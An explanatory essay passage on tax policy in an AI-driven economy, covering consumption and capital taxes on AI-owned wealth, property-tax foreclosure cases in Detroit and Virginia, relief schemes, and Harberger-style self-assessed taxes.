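Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to make up the shortfall in revenue. In an economy where nobody earns wages, a lasting consumption tax is equivalent to a levy on existing wealth. A rate of 25 per cent takes a fifth of what that wealth can buy, and a rate of 900 per cent takes nine tenths. Korinek and Lockwood set aside an explicit wealth levy, partly because it could be criticised as expropriation, but they acknowledge that an unexpected rise in the consumption tax has the same effect. In their model, the government distributes the revenue equally, so everyone's consumption approaches the same level as the tax rises without limit. At very high rates, humans who live on their assets would lose nearly all the purchasing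 power of their wealth and receive an equal share of the total, which could be diluted in the same way as a land dividend.

Ramsey's ideas become relevant again once few people work, because taxes can then rise. Economists now mostly favour similar taxes on all goods, since the harm that taxes do to work incentives limits how high they can go. With few people working, this limit disappears. The harm from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so untaxed activities matter more when rates are high. A tax on all goods makes a dishwasher more expensive, for example, but does not tax the time people spend washing up by hand. Governments could correct for this by taxing different goods at different rates, as Ramsey proposed.

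Weinzierl doubts that this would be worth the trouble. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025), he argues that if AI makes society very rich, low tax rates will fund everything the government does and cause little distortion. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent to replace all its current taxes. If the economy grew tenfold and public spending only doubled, a fifth of that rate would be enough. Any need for heavy taxes would then come from a wish to redistribute or from digital minds' demand for public services.

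The case for taxing fixed factors depends less on how high taxes have to be, because taxing them does not shrink their supply. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that radio spectrum, orbital slots, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can replicate may also be fixed factors. They warn that some inputs only appear fixed (higher prices could lead firms to discover new rare earth deposits, for example) and that taxing these heavily would reduce growth.

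Their formula for the best tax on a fixed factor also limits how high the tax should go. If the government cannot raise the consumption tax any further, it should raise the tax on land until people who own more land are no longer better off, on average, than people who own less. Strictly, the covariance between the amount of land people own and the value to them of an extra dollar should be zero. This protects landowners more than Ramsey's rule, which would take all the revenue from land whoever owned it. But it protects them only as a group. A human with a valuable plot and nothing else would still pay a high rate if most landowners were rich.

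### Harvesting the owner of capital

In the second stage, autonomous AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of what it produces. A tax on human consumption would then raise very little, so Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing that capital directly. They compare the AI to a growing tree and ask how much of it humans should harvest each year.

The model has one AI that owns all the capital and one representative human who lives on the tax revenue. After the AI has spent what it wants, the capital grows by a factor *G* each year, and the government takes a share τ of the result. In year *t*, the human consumes τ(1 − τ)ᵗGᵗ⁺¹ times the initial capital. Welfare is the sum of the logarithms of yearly consumption, with each year counting β times as much as the year before. Leaving out the terms that do not depend on the tax, the government chooses τ to maximise

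Σ βᵗ[ln τ + t ln(1 − τ)].

The first term is the gain from taking more each year, and the second is the loss from having less capital to tax later. The two balance when τ = 1 − β, roughly the rate at which humans discount the future. If β is 0.96, the tax is 4 per cent. If $100 of capital grows to $120 in a year, humans take $4.80 and the AI keeps $115.20.

Growth does not affect the tax rate in this version because utility is assumed to be logarithmic. If people care more than this assumption implies about keeping their consumption even over time, they want to consume some of the future growth early. For one such case with growth of 20 per cent, Korinek and Lockwood calculate a tax of about 11 per cent.

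The model puts no weight on the AI's own welfare, so the only reason to limit the tax is to protect future revenue from the AI. Weinzierl asks why an AI beyond human control would let humans tax it at all. This is a serious problem for the model as a plan to protect humans, but it disappears if the taxpayers are human and the government answers to a digital majority.

Korinek and Lockwood do not consider that reversal, but their algebra also applies to it. In an illustrative case, humans own capital, while digital minds set the tax, live on the revenue and give no weight to human welfare. If digital minds also discount the future by 4 per cent per calendar year, they tax that capital at 4 per cent a year. Human wealth then keeps growing as long as it earns more than about 4.2 per cent a year after subtracting what its owners spend.

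A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human, and discounts the future according to the time it experiences, would choose to collect 4 per cent of human wealth every subjective year, which is about nine hours of ordinary time. The table shows how much humans would lose if their wealth did not grow.

| How the taxing minds discount | Share of human wealth taken in a calendar year | Time until half is gone |
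|---|---|---|
| 4% per calendar year | 4% | 17 years |
| 0.4% per subjective year | 98% | 9 weeks |
| 4% per subjective year | Almost 100% | 6 days |

In the last case, even if human capital doubled every three weeks before tax, the tax would still halve it in about nine days. But the result depends heavily on impatience, and AI systems may be more patient than humans, as Korinek and Stiglitz suggested. A fast mind that discounted by 0.004 per cent per subjective year would choose the same tax as a human who discounts by 4 per cent a year.

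### When fairness changes the answer

Ramsey's rule takes no account of who buys each good. It recommends high taxes on necessities, including food and other bodily needs, because people keep buying them when the price rises. Stiglitz finds this "distinctly unpleasant" and also sees a problem in the logic. If everyone were identical, a lump-sum tax would be fair and efficient. Governments avoid lump-sum taxes because people differ in what they can afford, so a theory that starts by excluding such taxes should not then ignore those differences.

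Economists include them by giving a dollar more weight when a poor person loses it. *Commodity Taxation and Social Welfare* (2000) presents a "generalised Ramsey rule" that combines redistribution with the aim of raising revenue. In the simple case above, let *w* be the weight on a dollar that buyers of a good lose, and *c* the cost of the government's last dollar of revenue. The best tax becomes

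θ = (1 − w/c)/ε.

Small changes in the weight given to buyers' losses can change the tax a lot. In the earlier example, *c* is about 1.053 and the inelastic good is taxed at 25 per cent. If its buyers are slightly poorer than average and a dollar they lose counts as $1.04, the tax falls to 6 per cent, assuming the government can raise the missing revenue elsewhere at the same cost. If they are richer and their dollar counts as 90 cents, the tax rises to 72.5 per cent.

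Weights of this kind would protect poor humans, but not rich ones, in any society that counted their welfare equally. If most digital minds lived at subsistence, nearly all human property owners might count as rich. The rule also doesn't address whether a majority may single out a minority. It treats two people with the same income and needs alike only if they are equally able to avoid the tax.

Weinzierl argues that taxation should be judged by more than total welfare because it also helps make the political and economic system legitimate. He says this is why most countries tax capital, even though standard theory advises against it. In his example, legitimacy requires the owners of AI to pay more tax than would be efficient. By the same reasoning, legitimacy could require a digital majority to tax humans less than would be efficient, if taxpayers of every kind would otherwise stop regarding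 the system as fair.

Efficiency also favours some restraint in taxing wealth when owners anticipate future taxes. A tax on existing wealth leaves behaviour unchanged only if nobody saw it coming and nobody expects another. Korinek and Lockwood mention this problem, which economists call time inconsistency, as a further reason not to rely on an explicit levy. Digital minds that had watched humans lose their savings to such a tax would have good reason to save less or to keep their savings elsewhere.

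## When land is valuable and its owner has little income

The tax on a valuable plot can exceed the entire income of the family living on it. Some families sell and become rich, while others lose both the plot and most of its value. The outcome depends on how assessors value the plot, whether anyone will lend to the family, and who keeps the money if the government sells the plot.

### From assessment to eviction

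Tax foreclosure is the loss of property to the state or a buyer because the owner has not paid the tax on it. American states differ in the details, but the usual order is close to Michigan's:

1. A local assessor estimates what the property would sell for. The owner can appeal to a tribunal.
2. The local council sets a tax rate, and the assessor decides whether the owner qualifies for any exemption.
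3. If the owner does not pay the bill on time, the treasurer adds interest and penalties under state law.
4. The debt becomes a lien, a claim on the property itself. This usually happens automatically. Some governments sell the lien to a private investor, who then collects the debt.
5. The county asks a court for a judgment of foreclosure. The judge checks that the county tried to notify the owner, who can still redeem the property by paying before a deadline.
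6. The county auctions the property to the highest bidder.
7. If the former owner still lives there, the buyer asks a court for possession, and an officer carries out the eviction.

The council decides how much money to raise, and most of the later steps apply existing rules, so no official has to decide that this family should lose its home. A digital majority that kept the same procedure would therefore need to control only the bodies that set tax rates and exemptions, and the courts could work as before. Many Native American owners lost land through tax sales after the government made it taxable.

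### A bill that outgrows an income

Suppose a family with an income of $40,000 a year owns a site worth $200,000, and the council taxes site value at 1 per cent. The site's value grows by 20 per cent a year and the family's income by 3 per cent.

| Year | Site value | Tax bill | Income | Bill as share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | $2,000 | $40,000 | 5% |
| 5 | $498,000 | $4,977 | $46,371 | 11% |
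| 10 | $1.24 million | $12,383 | $53,757 | 23% |
| 15 | $3.08 million | $30,814 | $62,319 | 49% |
| 20 | $7.67 million | $76,675 | $72,244 | 106% |

Few places sustain such growth for so long. Gorey (2026), in *Understanding Property Tax Revolts*, an explainer for the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy, reports that American home prices have risen by more than 50 per cent since January 2020, or roughly 6 to 7 per cent a year. At 7 per cent a year, the family's bill would take 79 years to match its income.

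The example also keeps the tax rate at 1 per cent, but councils often lower the rate when prices rise. This is why American property taxes have risen only slightly faster than inflation since 2020. If every site in the town gained 20 per cent in value a year but the council's spending grew by only 3 per cent, the family would still pay 5 per cent of its income. Its bill outgrows its income only if its own site gains value faster than the others, or if the council's spending grows faster than the family's income. Both seem possible for biological humans in a digital economy, because developers may want one particular plot for a data centre, and a digital majority may want public spending to grow as fast as its own economy.

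Even so, the family in the table is not poor. If it sells in year 15, it will have paid about $175,000 in tax and will receive $3.08 million. The tax then displaces the family, but expropriates it only if the family cannot get the land's value out. That can happen if the assessor overvalues the land, if nobody will lend the family money until it sells, or if the family loses its equity (the property's value minus the debts on it).

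### What data centres have done to tax bills

The closest real case to the example is in Prince William County, Virginia, where two developers planned a data-centre complex called the Digital Gateway. Data Center Dynamics' *Prince William landowners sue county over increased tax* reports that landowners had agreed to sell once the zoning became final. The county approved the rezoning in December 2023, but opponents sued and the sales stalled. Meanwhile, the county raised its valuation of one 76.5-acre parcel from $1.62 million to over $25 million. Twenty owners sued the county, arguing that it was taxing them as if they had already sold.

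Owners also lost an earlier tax break because of the rezoning. Virginia lets counties tax farms, forests and open land according to their value in current use. An owner who asks for more intensive zoning must repay the tax saved over the previous five years, with interest, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *2025 Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025). In the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 02/14/2025 Counties Cities and Towns* (2025), one owner wrote that the yearly tax had risen from $8,000 to $600,000 and that the county was threatening foreclosure. Opponents replied that the owners stood to make tens of millions of dollars and had signed contracts requiring them to pay the tax until the sale closed.

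The county cut its valuation from $1.5 million to $329,000 an acre, according to Potomac Local News' *Complaints spark 2nd review of PW Digital Gateway area property values* (2024). Bristow Beat's *Pageland Lane Residents' Property Taxes Plummet Following Rezoning* reports that the discounts in the county's first 2024 assessments left some owners paying less than before. But the local blog Green Risks' *The Digital Gateway* (2025) reports that owners had withheld at least $1.9 million, and that a court found no remedy for them in the tax code. A bill to delay such taxes until the zoning was final passed the state senate but failed in a house subcommittee.

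On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeals of Virginia held that the rezoning was void from the start because the county had not advertised it properly (Boleman 2026, *Prince William County data center rezoning is void ab initio*). The developers have appealed. If the ruling stands, the county taxed these owners on the value of a building permission that never legally existed.

Owners who want to keep farming are better off under a law like Virginia's, because an offer does not change the current use of their land. Without such a law, large offers could raise their taxes sharply. Space Daily's *A Wisconsin family sold 173 acres at Port Washington* (2026) reports that land with an official market value of $590,000 sold for $10.2 million. If an assessor applied that price to a neighbouring farm and the tax rate stayed the same, the farmer's bill would be 17 times as high. Moneywise reports that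 farmers in Indiana already complain that inflated offers are raising taxes even for those who refuse to sell, but it gives no figures for the increase.

Data centres also pay tax, so they can lower their neighbours' bills. *This Virginia Resident Got a More Valuable Home* (Bolt, 2026), an article for a conservative website, describes a homeowner whose house gained 67 per cent in value while the tax bill fell by 12 per cent. The tax on each dollar of the home's value must have fallen by almost half. One homeowner is little evidence of the average effect, but the mechanism is sound wherever data centres pay the normal rate, which they do not always do. In April 2026 Georgia's legislature kept a lucrative tax break for them and gave homeowners new property tax relief, though less than its leaders had promised in January, according to *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax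 Push* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

### Over-assessment in Detroit

Detroit homes were cheap, but many owners still lost them to property tax. Michigan's constitution forbids assessors to value a home for tax at more than half its market price. Michigan Public (2018) reports that Detroit broke this limit for 55 to 85 per cent of its homes between 2009 and 2015, according to data gathered by law professor Bernadette Atuahene. Nearly a quarter of the city's properties went through tax foreclosure between 2011 and 2015.

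Atuahene and Berry (2019), in *Taxed Out*, estimated that illegal over-assessment caused 10 per cent of the foreclosures in those five years. They controlled for purchase price, location and time of sale, since cheap homes in poor districts might have had more foreclosures anyway. For the lowest-valued homes, the share was 25 per cent, according to the introduction to an extract from a later book by Atuahene (2025).

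By this estimate, nine in ten of the foreclosures would have happened even with lawful assessments. Poverty alone could explain many of them, and so could the difficulty of getting help. Unicorn Riot's *Detroit Coalition Pursues Justice for Illegally Foreclosed Families* (2018) reports that only 4,000 of about 40,000 eligible households received the city's exemption for poor homeowners. The Bonnett family qualified for it but did not know it existed. They lost their home in 2015, and it sold at auction for $500.

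Detroit's assessments have improved since then, although the local news outlet BridgeDetroit reports that a 2020 University of Chicago study still found illegal assessments on about a third of homes. Good Morning America cites a 2021 study that found property tax rates 10 to 13 per cent higher for Black and Hispanic residents across the United States. If assessors regularly overvalue what a group's members own, the group can pay more even when no law names it. We can only guess whether this would happen to humans in a digital society. Better data and software could also make assessments more accurate.

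### Owners who cannot borrow

A household has a liquidity constraint when it owns enough to pay a bill but cannot turn its property into cash in time. In *Taxing Property in Developing Countries*, Brockmeyer, Estefan and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in Mexico City, where many households have little access to credit. They used tax records, sharp increases in tax rates and an experiment in which the city sent letters to owners who had not paid.

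In an early summary of the research, Suarez Serrato, one of its four authors, reported that a 10 per cent increase in the tax rate raised revenue by only 3 to 7 per cent and led more owners not to pay. Reminder letters brought in significantly more money.

Brockmeyer and colleagues modeled two ways a property tax can hurt owners. A higher rate strains households that pay but have no cash to spare, while tougher enforcement exposes those that do not pay to fines and seizure. They found that raising rates could still improve welfare overall, whereas tougher enforcement could reduce it. They did not measure how many people lost their homes. Their results do suggest that a government can raise property taxes without much harm if it is lenient with owners who are short of cash, but a government hostile to those owners would have little reason to be lenient.

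Some owners cannot borrow even against valuable land. The Gullah Geechee are descendants of enslaved people on the south-eastern coast of the United States. On Hilton Head in South Carolina and Sapelo Island in Georgia, demand for holiday homes has raised the value of land their families have owned for generations. Much of this land was inherited without a will, so dozens of relatives may each own an undivided share. Banks seldom lend against such a title, so a family can lose a valuable plot over a tax debt that a bank would readily cover for an owner with a clear title. Retired humans with clear titles would find it easier to borrow, and more valuable land would make their loans safer.

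### What owners keep after a tax sale

Until 2023, some American governments kept all the proceeds when they sold property to collect unpaid taxes. Hennepin County in Minnesota sold Geraldine Tyler's flat for $40,000 to collect a debt of about $15,000, and kept the other $25,000. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the county could collect its debt but had to return the surplus, because keeping it took property without the just compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires.

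The ruling left open what happens when an auction price is far below the property's market value. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question in June 2026, in *Pung v. Isabella County*. A Michigan assessor had wrongly denied the Pung family the lower tax rate for a main home. The family appealed and won, but the assessor charged the extra tax again for another year, and the family refused to pay it. The county auctioned the house, which it had valued at $194,400, to collect $2,242. The house sold for $76,008, and its buyer resold it within 18 months for $195,000. The county kept all the proceeds until a federal court ordered it to return $73,766.

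The family wanted compensation based on the market value, but the court held that the surplus from a fairly conducted auction is enough. It reasoned that many tax sales would lose money if governments had to pay the difference. For example, a county that sold a $100,000 house for $60,000 to collect a $20,000 debt would have to pay the owner $80,000, which is $20,000 more than it received. The court also thought the rule fair because owners can usually refinance or sell before the county forecloses. That reasoning is much weaker for an owner who cannot borrow, and it would fail completely for humans under the ban on land sales that Korinek and Stiglitz considered.

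Returning the surplus protects owners less when the auction price is low. The Pungs lost about $118,000 over a disputed debt of $2,242. In a separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas cites a brief which found that properties in Washington tax-lien sales fetched $17,400 on average, against an average assessed value of $578,100. Thomas points out that governments once had to try selling the owner's movable goods first, and could then sell only as much land as the debt required. The court left such questions about fair procedure open. *Pung v. Isabella County Clarifies the Post-Tyler Tax Foreclosure Landscape* (Karpchuk and Lycoyannis, 2026) concludes that owners can still challenge unfair procedures.

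If a digital economy brought many well-informed buyers to every auction, land might sell for much closer to its market value. Humans who lost their land would then keep most of that value under the *Tyler* rule, unless a later court or constitutional amendment overturned the rule.

### Four kinds of relief

The table shows how four existing kinds of relief would affect the family from the earlier example in year 20, if each had applied from the start. The last row assumes that deferred tax carries interest of 8 per cent a year.

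| Relief | Tax paid in year 20 | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| None | $76,675 | 106% |
| First $250,000 of value exempt | $74,175 | 103% |
| Tax limited to 5% of income | $3,612 | 5% |
| Taxable value grows by at most 2% a year | $2,972 | 4% |
| Deferral until sale or death | $0, with about $683,000 owed | 0% |

More than a dozen American states have circuit breakers, which limit property tax to a share of income for at least some homeowners. In Gorey's example, a homeowner with an income of $10,000 and a bill of $2,000 pays only $500. Circuit breakers protect people who are rich in land and poor in cash well, but other taxpayers have to replace the money. In year 20, they would give up $73,000 to help a family whose site is worth $7.67 million, and digital minds living at subsistence might well refuse to contribute.

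Since the 1970s, California's Proposition 13 has limited the yearly growth in a home's taxable value to 2 per cent, or to inflation if that is lower, until the home changes hands. The new owner then pays tax on the full price. Gorey compares two Los Angeles homes worth $947,000 each. A family that moved in 14 years ago pays $5,212 a year, while a family that has just bought its home pays $11,172. ITEP's *Anti-Tax Revolts Backfire* criticises such limits as poorly targeted and prefers circuit breakers.

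In a digital society, this kind of cap could favour digital owners. A digital mind or a company might hold land for centuries without triggering a new valuation, while land owned by humans would change hands at least once a lifetime. Unless the law exempted inheritance, each human generation would start again with a tax based on market value.

Most states also limit property taxes in other ways. Langley, Paquin and Um (2025), in *Understanding State Property Tax Limits*, count 47 states with some limit on property taxes. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, favours levy limits, which restrict how fast a community's total property tax revenue can grow. A levy limit would stop a council from automatically collecting more tax when all land prices rise. It would give less protection to a human whose plot gains value faster than everyone else's, because the council could collect a larger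 share of the same total from that plot.

Deferral looks the most generous to owners, since they pay nothing until they sell or die. Whether it leaves them with anything depends on how fast the debt grows compared with the land. If the tax rate is *t*, the interest rate is *i* and the land's value grows at *g*, then after *n* unpaid yearly bills the debt is the following fraction of the land's value:

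t(qⁿ − 1)/(q − 1), where q = (1 + i)/(1 + g).

If interest is higher than growth, *q* is greater than 1, and the debt eventually consumes all of the property. The next table shows how many bills this takes at 8 per cent interest.

| Yearly tax on site value | Value constant | Value grows 3% a year | Value grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 bills | 38 bills | Never; debt stays below 10% of value |
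| 2.5% | 19 bills | 23 bills | Never; debt stays below 25% |
| 5% | 13 bills | 15 bills | Never; debt stays below 50% |

If the value of the land stays constant, a homeowner who starts deferring a 1 per cent tax at 65 will owe more than the land is worth by age 93, or by 77 if the tax is 5 per cent. Deferral works best when land values rise quickly, as in the example of the family. But land prices cannot outgrow interest rates for ever, because investors would borrow to buy land until its price was too high to keep rising so fast. An owner who defers for long enough at market interest will therefore lose the land's entire value, unless the government charges less interest or limits the debt to part of that value.

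### Campaigns to abolish the tax on homes

Some American campaigners want to end property tax on homes. In November 2026, 62 per cent of Florida voters approved Amendment 3, just above the required 60 per cent, according to Goñi-Lessan (2026) in *Florida approves Amendment 3 tax cut*. It raises the exemption for a main home from $50,000 to $150,000 in 2027 and $250,000 in 2028, but doesn't affect school taxes. The amendment also directs the legislature to work towards exempting the full value. Property tax measures elsewhere had mixed results, according to Ownwell's *What the 2026 midterm election results mean for your property taxes* (2026), and an initiative to abolish the tax in Ohio did not qualify for the 2026 ballot.

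A $250,000 exemption would at first cover the whole site in the example, but only about 3 per cent of its value in year 20. Abolishing property tax would remove the risk of losing a home to it, but governments would probably want to raise the money another way. Gorey cites an estimate by Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation that Florida would have to raise its average sales tax from 7.02 to 15.34 per cent to replace the revenue from all property taxes. Humans living on savings would then pay more for what they bought, whether or not they owned a home.

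Young people who don't own land could also lose out. TaxProf Blog's *Red States Are Racing to Roll Back Property Taxes* (2026) cites research suggesting that low or capped property taxes push up home prices, which makes it harder for younger people to buy a home.

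## Self-assessed taxes that oblige owners to sell

Detroit's assessors overvalued most of the city's homes for years, and Prince William County taxed landowners as if they had already sold to data-centre developers. A self-assessed tax replaces the assessor with the owner, who declares what a property is worth, pays tax on that figure, and must sell to anyone who offers that amount. Owners who declare too little risk having to sell at a low price, while declaring too much raises their tax.

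### From honest valuation to a rule for all property

The economist Arnold Harberger proposed the scheme in *Issues of Tax Reform in Latin America* (1965) as a way to value farms and homes accurately without giving officials a chance to take bribes. In his version, owners must sell to any bidder willing to pay, say, 20 per cent more than the declared value. Lawyers disliked forcing people to sell, but Harberger replied that owners who declare the price they would willingly accept should not mind getting 20 per cent more. However, the tax gives owners a reason to declare less than they would accept. The premium itself also lowers the effective tax rate. An owner who wants $120,000 has to declare only $100,000, so a 7 per cent tax comes to 5.8 per cent of the selling price.

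In *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (2017), the lawyer Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl gave the scheme a larger purpose, which was to stop owners from holding out for more than they need. They would tax almost everything people own, including homes, factories, cars and company shares, and owners would have to sell at exactly the price they declared. Delta Air Lines took four years to get the web address delta.com, which first belonged to a small internet company. Posner and Weyl think their tax would have cut this to a minute. Under it, a property developer could draw a shape on a map and see at once what all the land inside would cost, without alerting the owners.

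Firms looking for data-centre sites could use the same map. Under this rule, the Kentucky farmers who turned down $26 million could have kept their land only by valuing it at more than that, and a 7 per cent tax would then have cost them over $1.8 million a year.

Posner and Weyl suggest a rate of about 2.5 per cent a year if the only aim is to balance better use of property against owners' incentive to improve it. When they also count the benefits of spending the revenue, they suggest about 7 per cent. They estimate that the lower rate would transfer a third of the value of using property to the public, and the higher rate would collect about 60 per cent of all income from capital. Both shares fit the capitalisation formula for land, t/(r + t), when investors can earn 5 per cent elsewhere.

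### The price an owner should declare

Suppose a home is worth *v* to its owner, who would be equally happy to stay or to leave with that sum. The owner declares a price *p* and pays tax at a yearly rate *t*. Let F(*x*) be the chance that nobody would pay *x* or more for the home this year. The home then sells with probability 1 − F(*p*), and a sale leaves the owner better off by *p* − *v*. The best price is the one that maximises

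(1 − F(p))(p − v) − tp.

Raising the price by a dollar brings in an extra dollar if the home sells, costs *t* dollars in tax, and puts off some buyers. At *p* = *v* the owner doesn't mind putting buyers off, so only the first two effects count. If the chance of a sale at that price is greater than the tax rate, the owner gains by declaring more than *v*. If it is smaller, the owner gains by declaring less. Honesty is best only when

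t = 1 − F(v),

which means that the tax rate equals the chance that someone else values the home more than its owner does.

If the highest amount that anyone would pay is equally likely to be any figure from zero to *M*, the best price is

p = ½[v + (1 − t)M].

The table shows an invented example with a home worth $60,000 to its owner and a 7 per cent tax. In the second column, the bidders are ten times as rich, as they might be in a digital economy.

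| | Bids of up to $100,000 | Bids of up to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Best price to declare | $76,500 | $495,000 |
| Yearly tax | $5,355 | $34,650 |
| Chance of a sale within a year | 23.5% | 50.5% |
| Chance of still owning the home after five years | 26% | 3% |
| Yearly tax if the owner rules out a sale | $7,000 | $70,000 |
| Tax rate at which honesty is best | 40% | 94% |

The five-year figures assume that each year's bids are independent and that the owner declares the same price every time.

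A single tax rate can't get every owner to declare their true value, because owners value their homes differently. DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018), in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, describe a solution by economists Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman. The tax on each extra dollar of declared value would equal the chance of a sale at that price. On average, the extra dollar from a possible sale would then cover the extra tax, so the owner would care only about which buyers the higher price puts off. Owners want to put off only buyers offering less than their own valuation, *v*, so every owner would do best to declare *v*. But the government would need to know the chance of a sale at every price, or at least convince owners that it did.

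### A good price and no security

Richer bidders leave the owner better off, by the owner's own valuation. An owner who faces bids of up to $1 million can expect to gain about $185,000 in the first year, after tax, while the same owner facing bids of up to $100,000 can expect to lose about $1,500. Selling a home for eight times what it is worth to its owner is not expropriation. But the owner loses security, because staying for certain would cost $70,000 a year, more than the home is worth to its owner in total.

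A seller also needs somewhere to live. If the same bidders want every comparable home, a replacement costs more, so the owner will want more money before leaving. Suppose the home's value to its owner also rises tenfold, to $600,000. The owner then declares $765,000, and the chance of a sale falls back to 23.5 per cent, but the tax rises to $53,550 a year. The yearly bill is now the greater danger, as it is for families who cannot pay an ordinary tax on valuable land.

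The forced sale itself causes a loss when the tax rate is above the one at which the owner would declare what the home is worth to them. At 60 per cent, the owner who faces bids of up to $100,000 would declare $50,000, pay $30,000 in tax and have an even chance of losing the home for $10,000 less than it is worth to them. People who are short of cash have to declare too little at much lower rates. At 7 per cent, someone who can spare $3,500 a year can declare no more than $50,000, however much they want to stay.

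Posner and Weyl would set the tax below the rate at which owners report their true valuations, because a high rate discourages investment. In their example, the chance of a sale is 30 per cent, and an owner could spend $75,000 on improvements that add $100,000 to a property's value. A 30 per cent tax would leave the owner $70,000 of the increase, too little to justify the work. A 10 per cent tax would leave $90,000, so the owner would go ahead. They calculate that the lower rate still achieves five ninths of the gain from better use of property and does only one ninth of the harm to investment. It also leads owners to ask for more than they would accept, so they profit from a sale. A digital majority that cared about growth would have the same reason to keep the rate low, at least on property that owners can improve, but less reason to do so on bare land.

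Even moderate rates would take much of a property's value before anyone bought it. Posner and Weyl estimate that a tax of 5 to 10 per cent would reduce the value of privately held capital by 50 to 75 per cent, and they discuss compensating "the owners thus expropriated". They call the choice of whom to compensate a political question, and humans in a digital society might have too few votes to settle it in their favour.

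The tax could also protect humans. At a rate of 7 per cent, a firm that declared its data centre worth $1 billion would owe $70 million a year, and any group of humans with enough money could buy the site at that price. Posner and Weyl argue that the public would keep receiving a reasonable income however large capital's share of the economy became. They consider paying out the revenue as a universal basic income. This would help humans who own little, as long as the law prevented newly copied minds from diluting the payments.

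### Athens, Taiwan and a laboratory

Ancient Athens used the threat of a forced exchange to find out who was rich. The city made wealthy citizens pay for warships and festival choruses. Under a procedure called *antidosis*, a man chosen for such a duty could challenge someone he thought richer, who then had to take over the duty, swap estates with him, or let a jury decide which of them should pay. If the challenged man was the poorer of the two, he should have welcomed the swap, so refusing it was evidence of wealth. Historians disagree about whether any Athenians completed an exchange.

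The procedure also gave people a way to harass their enemies. The orator Demosthenes, whose side of the story is the only one we have, says in the speech *Against Meidias* that he faced such a challenge days before his lawsuit against the guardians who had squandered his inheritance. A swap would have handed the lawsuit to the challenger along with the rest of the estate, so Demosthenes paid for the warship instead.

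Taiwan used an idea of the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen to try something closer to Harberger's scheme, but only the government could force a sale. Taiwan Today reports that Taiwan passed its urban land law in 1954 and began enforcing it two years later on 19,200 hectares in 60 areas. Owners declared the value of their land, and the government could tax it or buy it at that value. In *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, Chang (2012) studied the years from 1954 to 1977 and found that most owners declared less than the market value, mainly because the chance that the government would take their land was much lower than the tax rate.

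The owner's formula shows why this was rational. Suppose the government takes a fixed fraction *q* of plots each year, whatever their owners declare. An extra dollar of declared value then brings in *q* dollars on average and costs *t* dollars in tax, so the owner should declare as little as the law allows when *t* is larger than *q*. The few owners whose land the government did take lost money as a result, and Chang later wrote that compensation in Taiwan had been systematically too low.

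Posner and Weyl accept that self-assessment has failed when governments were the only buyers. They expect better results if anyone can buy, because owners will take the risk of a sale seriously. This is plausible, but it means that declared prices are accurate only where forced sales are common enough to frighten owners. If humans got used to hardly anyone using the right to buy, they would declare low values, and the first digital firms to use it widely could buy their homes cheaply.

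In the laboratory, DeSantis and colleagues tested the version with a varying tax rate. Four participants each owned a plot, and a developer needed all four. The researchers ran 30 negotiations under ordinary bargaining and 30 in which owners declared prices. With declared prices, the developer bought all the land over 50 per cent more often, and the total gains from trade were 124 per cent higher. But more owners held out for a price above what their plot was worth to them, although in theory none should.

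Some of the improvement may have come from removing bargaining, because a computer bought the plots whenever the declared prices added up to less than the project was worth. The experiment supports the claim that the tax helps developers assemble land, but it can't show how people behave when the plot is their home, because the researchers told each owner what the plot was worth.

A third group of 30 negotiations tested a rule much closer to an ordinary property tax. If an owner refused an offer, the refused amount became the plot's taxable value. This also raised the developer's success rate by more than 50 per cent, and owners who held out asked for less. A digital majority could therefore put pressure on holdouts even without a self-assessed tax.

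### Attachment, wealth and harassment

People often want much more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to half their participants at random and let them trade. Owners asked for far more than the others would pay, even after a chance to learn how the market worked. Marginal Revolution's *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (2017) objects that people who value their property by what they would accept for it would have to live with valuations based on what they would pay. An owner may not want to leave for less than $1 million, but would have to find the money to pay tax on that sum every year.

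Posner and Weyl reply, without offering data, that strong attachments are not very common and will become rarer as people get used to renting things. Their better argument is that people can already lose their homes. Tenants can lose theirs when a lease ends, mortgage lenders can force a sale, and governments can take land for public projects at a price that excludes sentimental value. Under the tax, an attached owner could at least declare a high value and receive it if forced to sell. But for humans who own their homes outright, the tax would add a risk they do not face now.

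Even some critics of ordinary ownership dislike the scheme. According to *In Defense of the Fee Simple* (2025), the legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell considers permanent land ownership out of date because it lets owners veto a sale for ever. Yet her *Property Attachments* (2019) criticises a tax that would put everyone's belongings "perpetually on the block". *Radical Markets*, the Cato Institute's review of the book in which Posner and Weyl developed their proposal, calls the forced sale of homes "horrific" and adds that most houses have close substitutes, so their owners have little monopoly power to abuse.

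Hanson is more sympathetic to the tax. In *Between Property and Liability*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he concedes that it can weaken property rights, but he treats an absolute right to refuse a sale as one extreme and a right only to compensation as the other. Although Hanson doesn't draw this conclusion, ems that adopted such a tax could buy up human land without damaging the legal institutions that, in his scenario, give them a reason to leave human property alone.

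Unequal wealth makes the problem worse, because a rich buyer can outbid a poor owner who needs the home more. Posner and Weyl answer that the tax would make property cheaper to buy, which would help the nearly 40 per cent of American families who rent. If a 10 per cent tax lowered prices by two thirds, the tax would come to a little over 3 per cent of the old price each year, compared with about 6 per cent for the mortgage and property tax on a typical house today. This is a fair point about first-time buyers, but lower prices would do little for retired humans with no mortgage, who would pay the new tax and also lose two thirds of their home's sale price. Posner and Weyl suggest that insurers could pay the tax in return for a share of the profit from a later sale.

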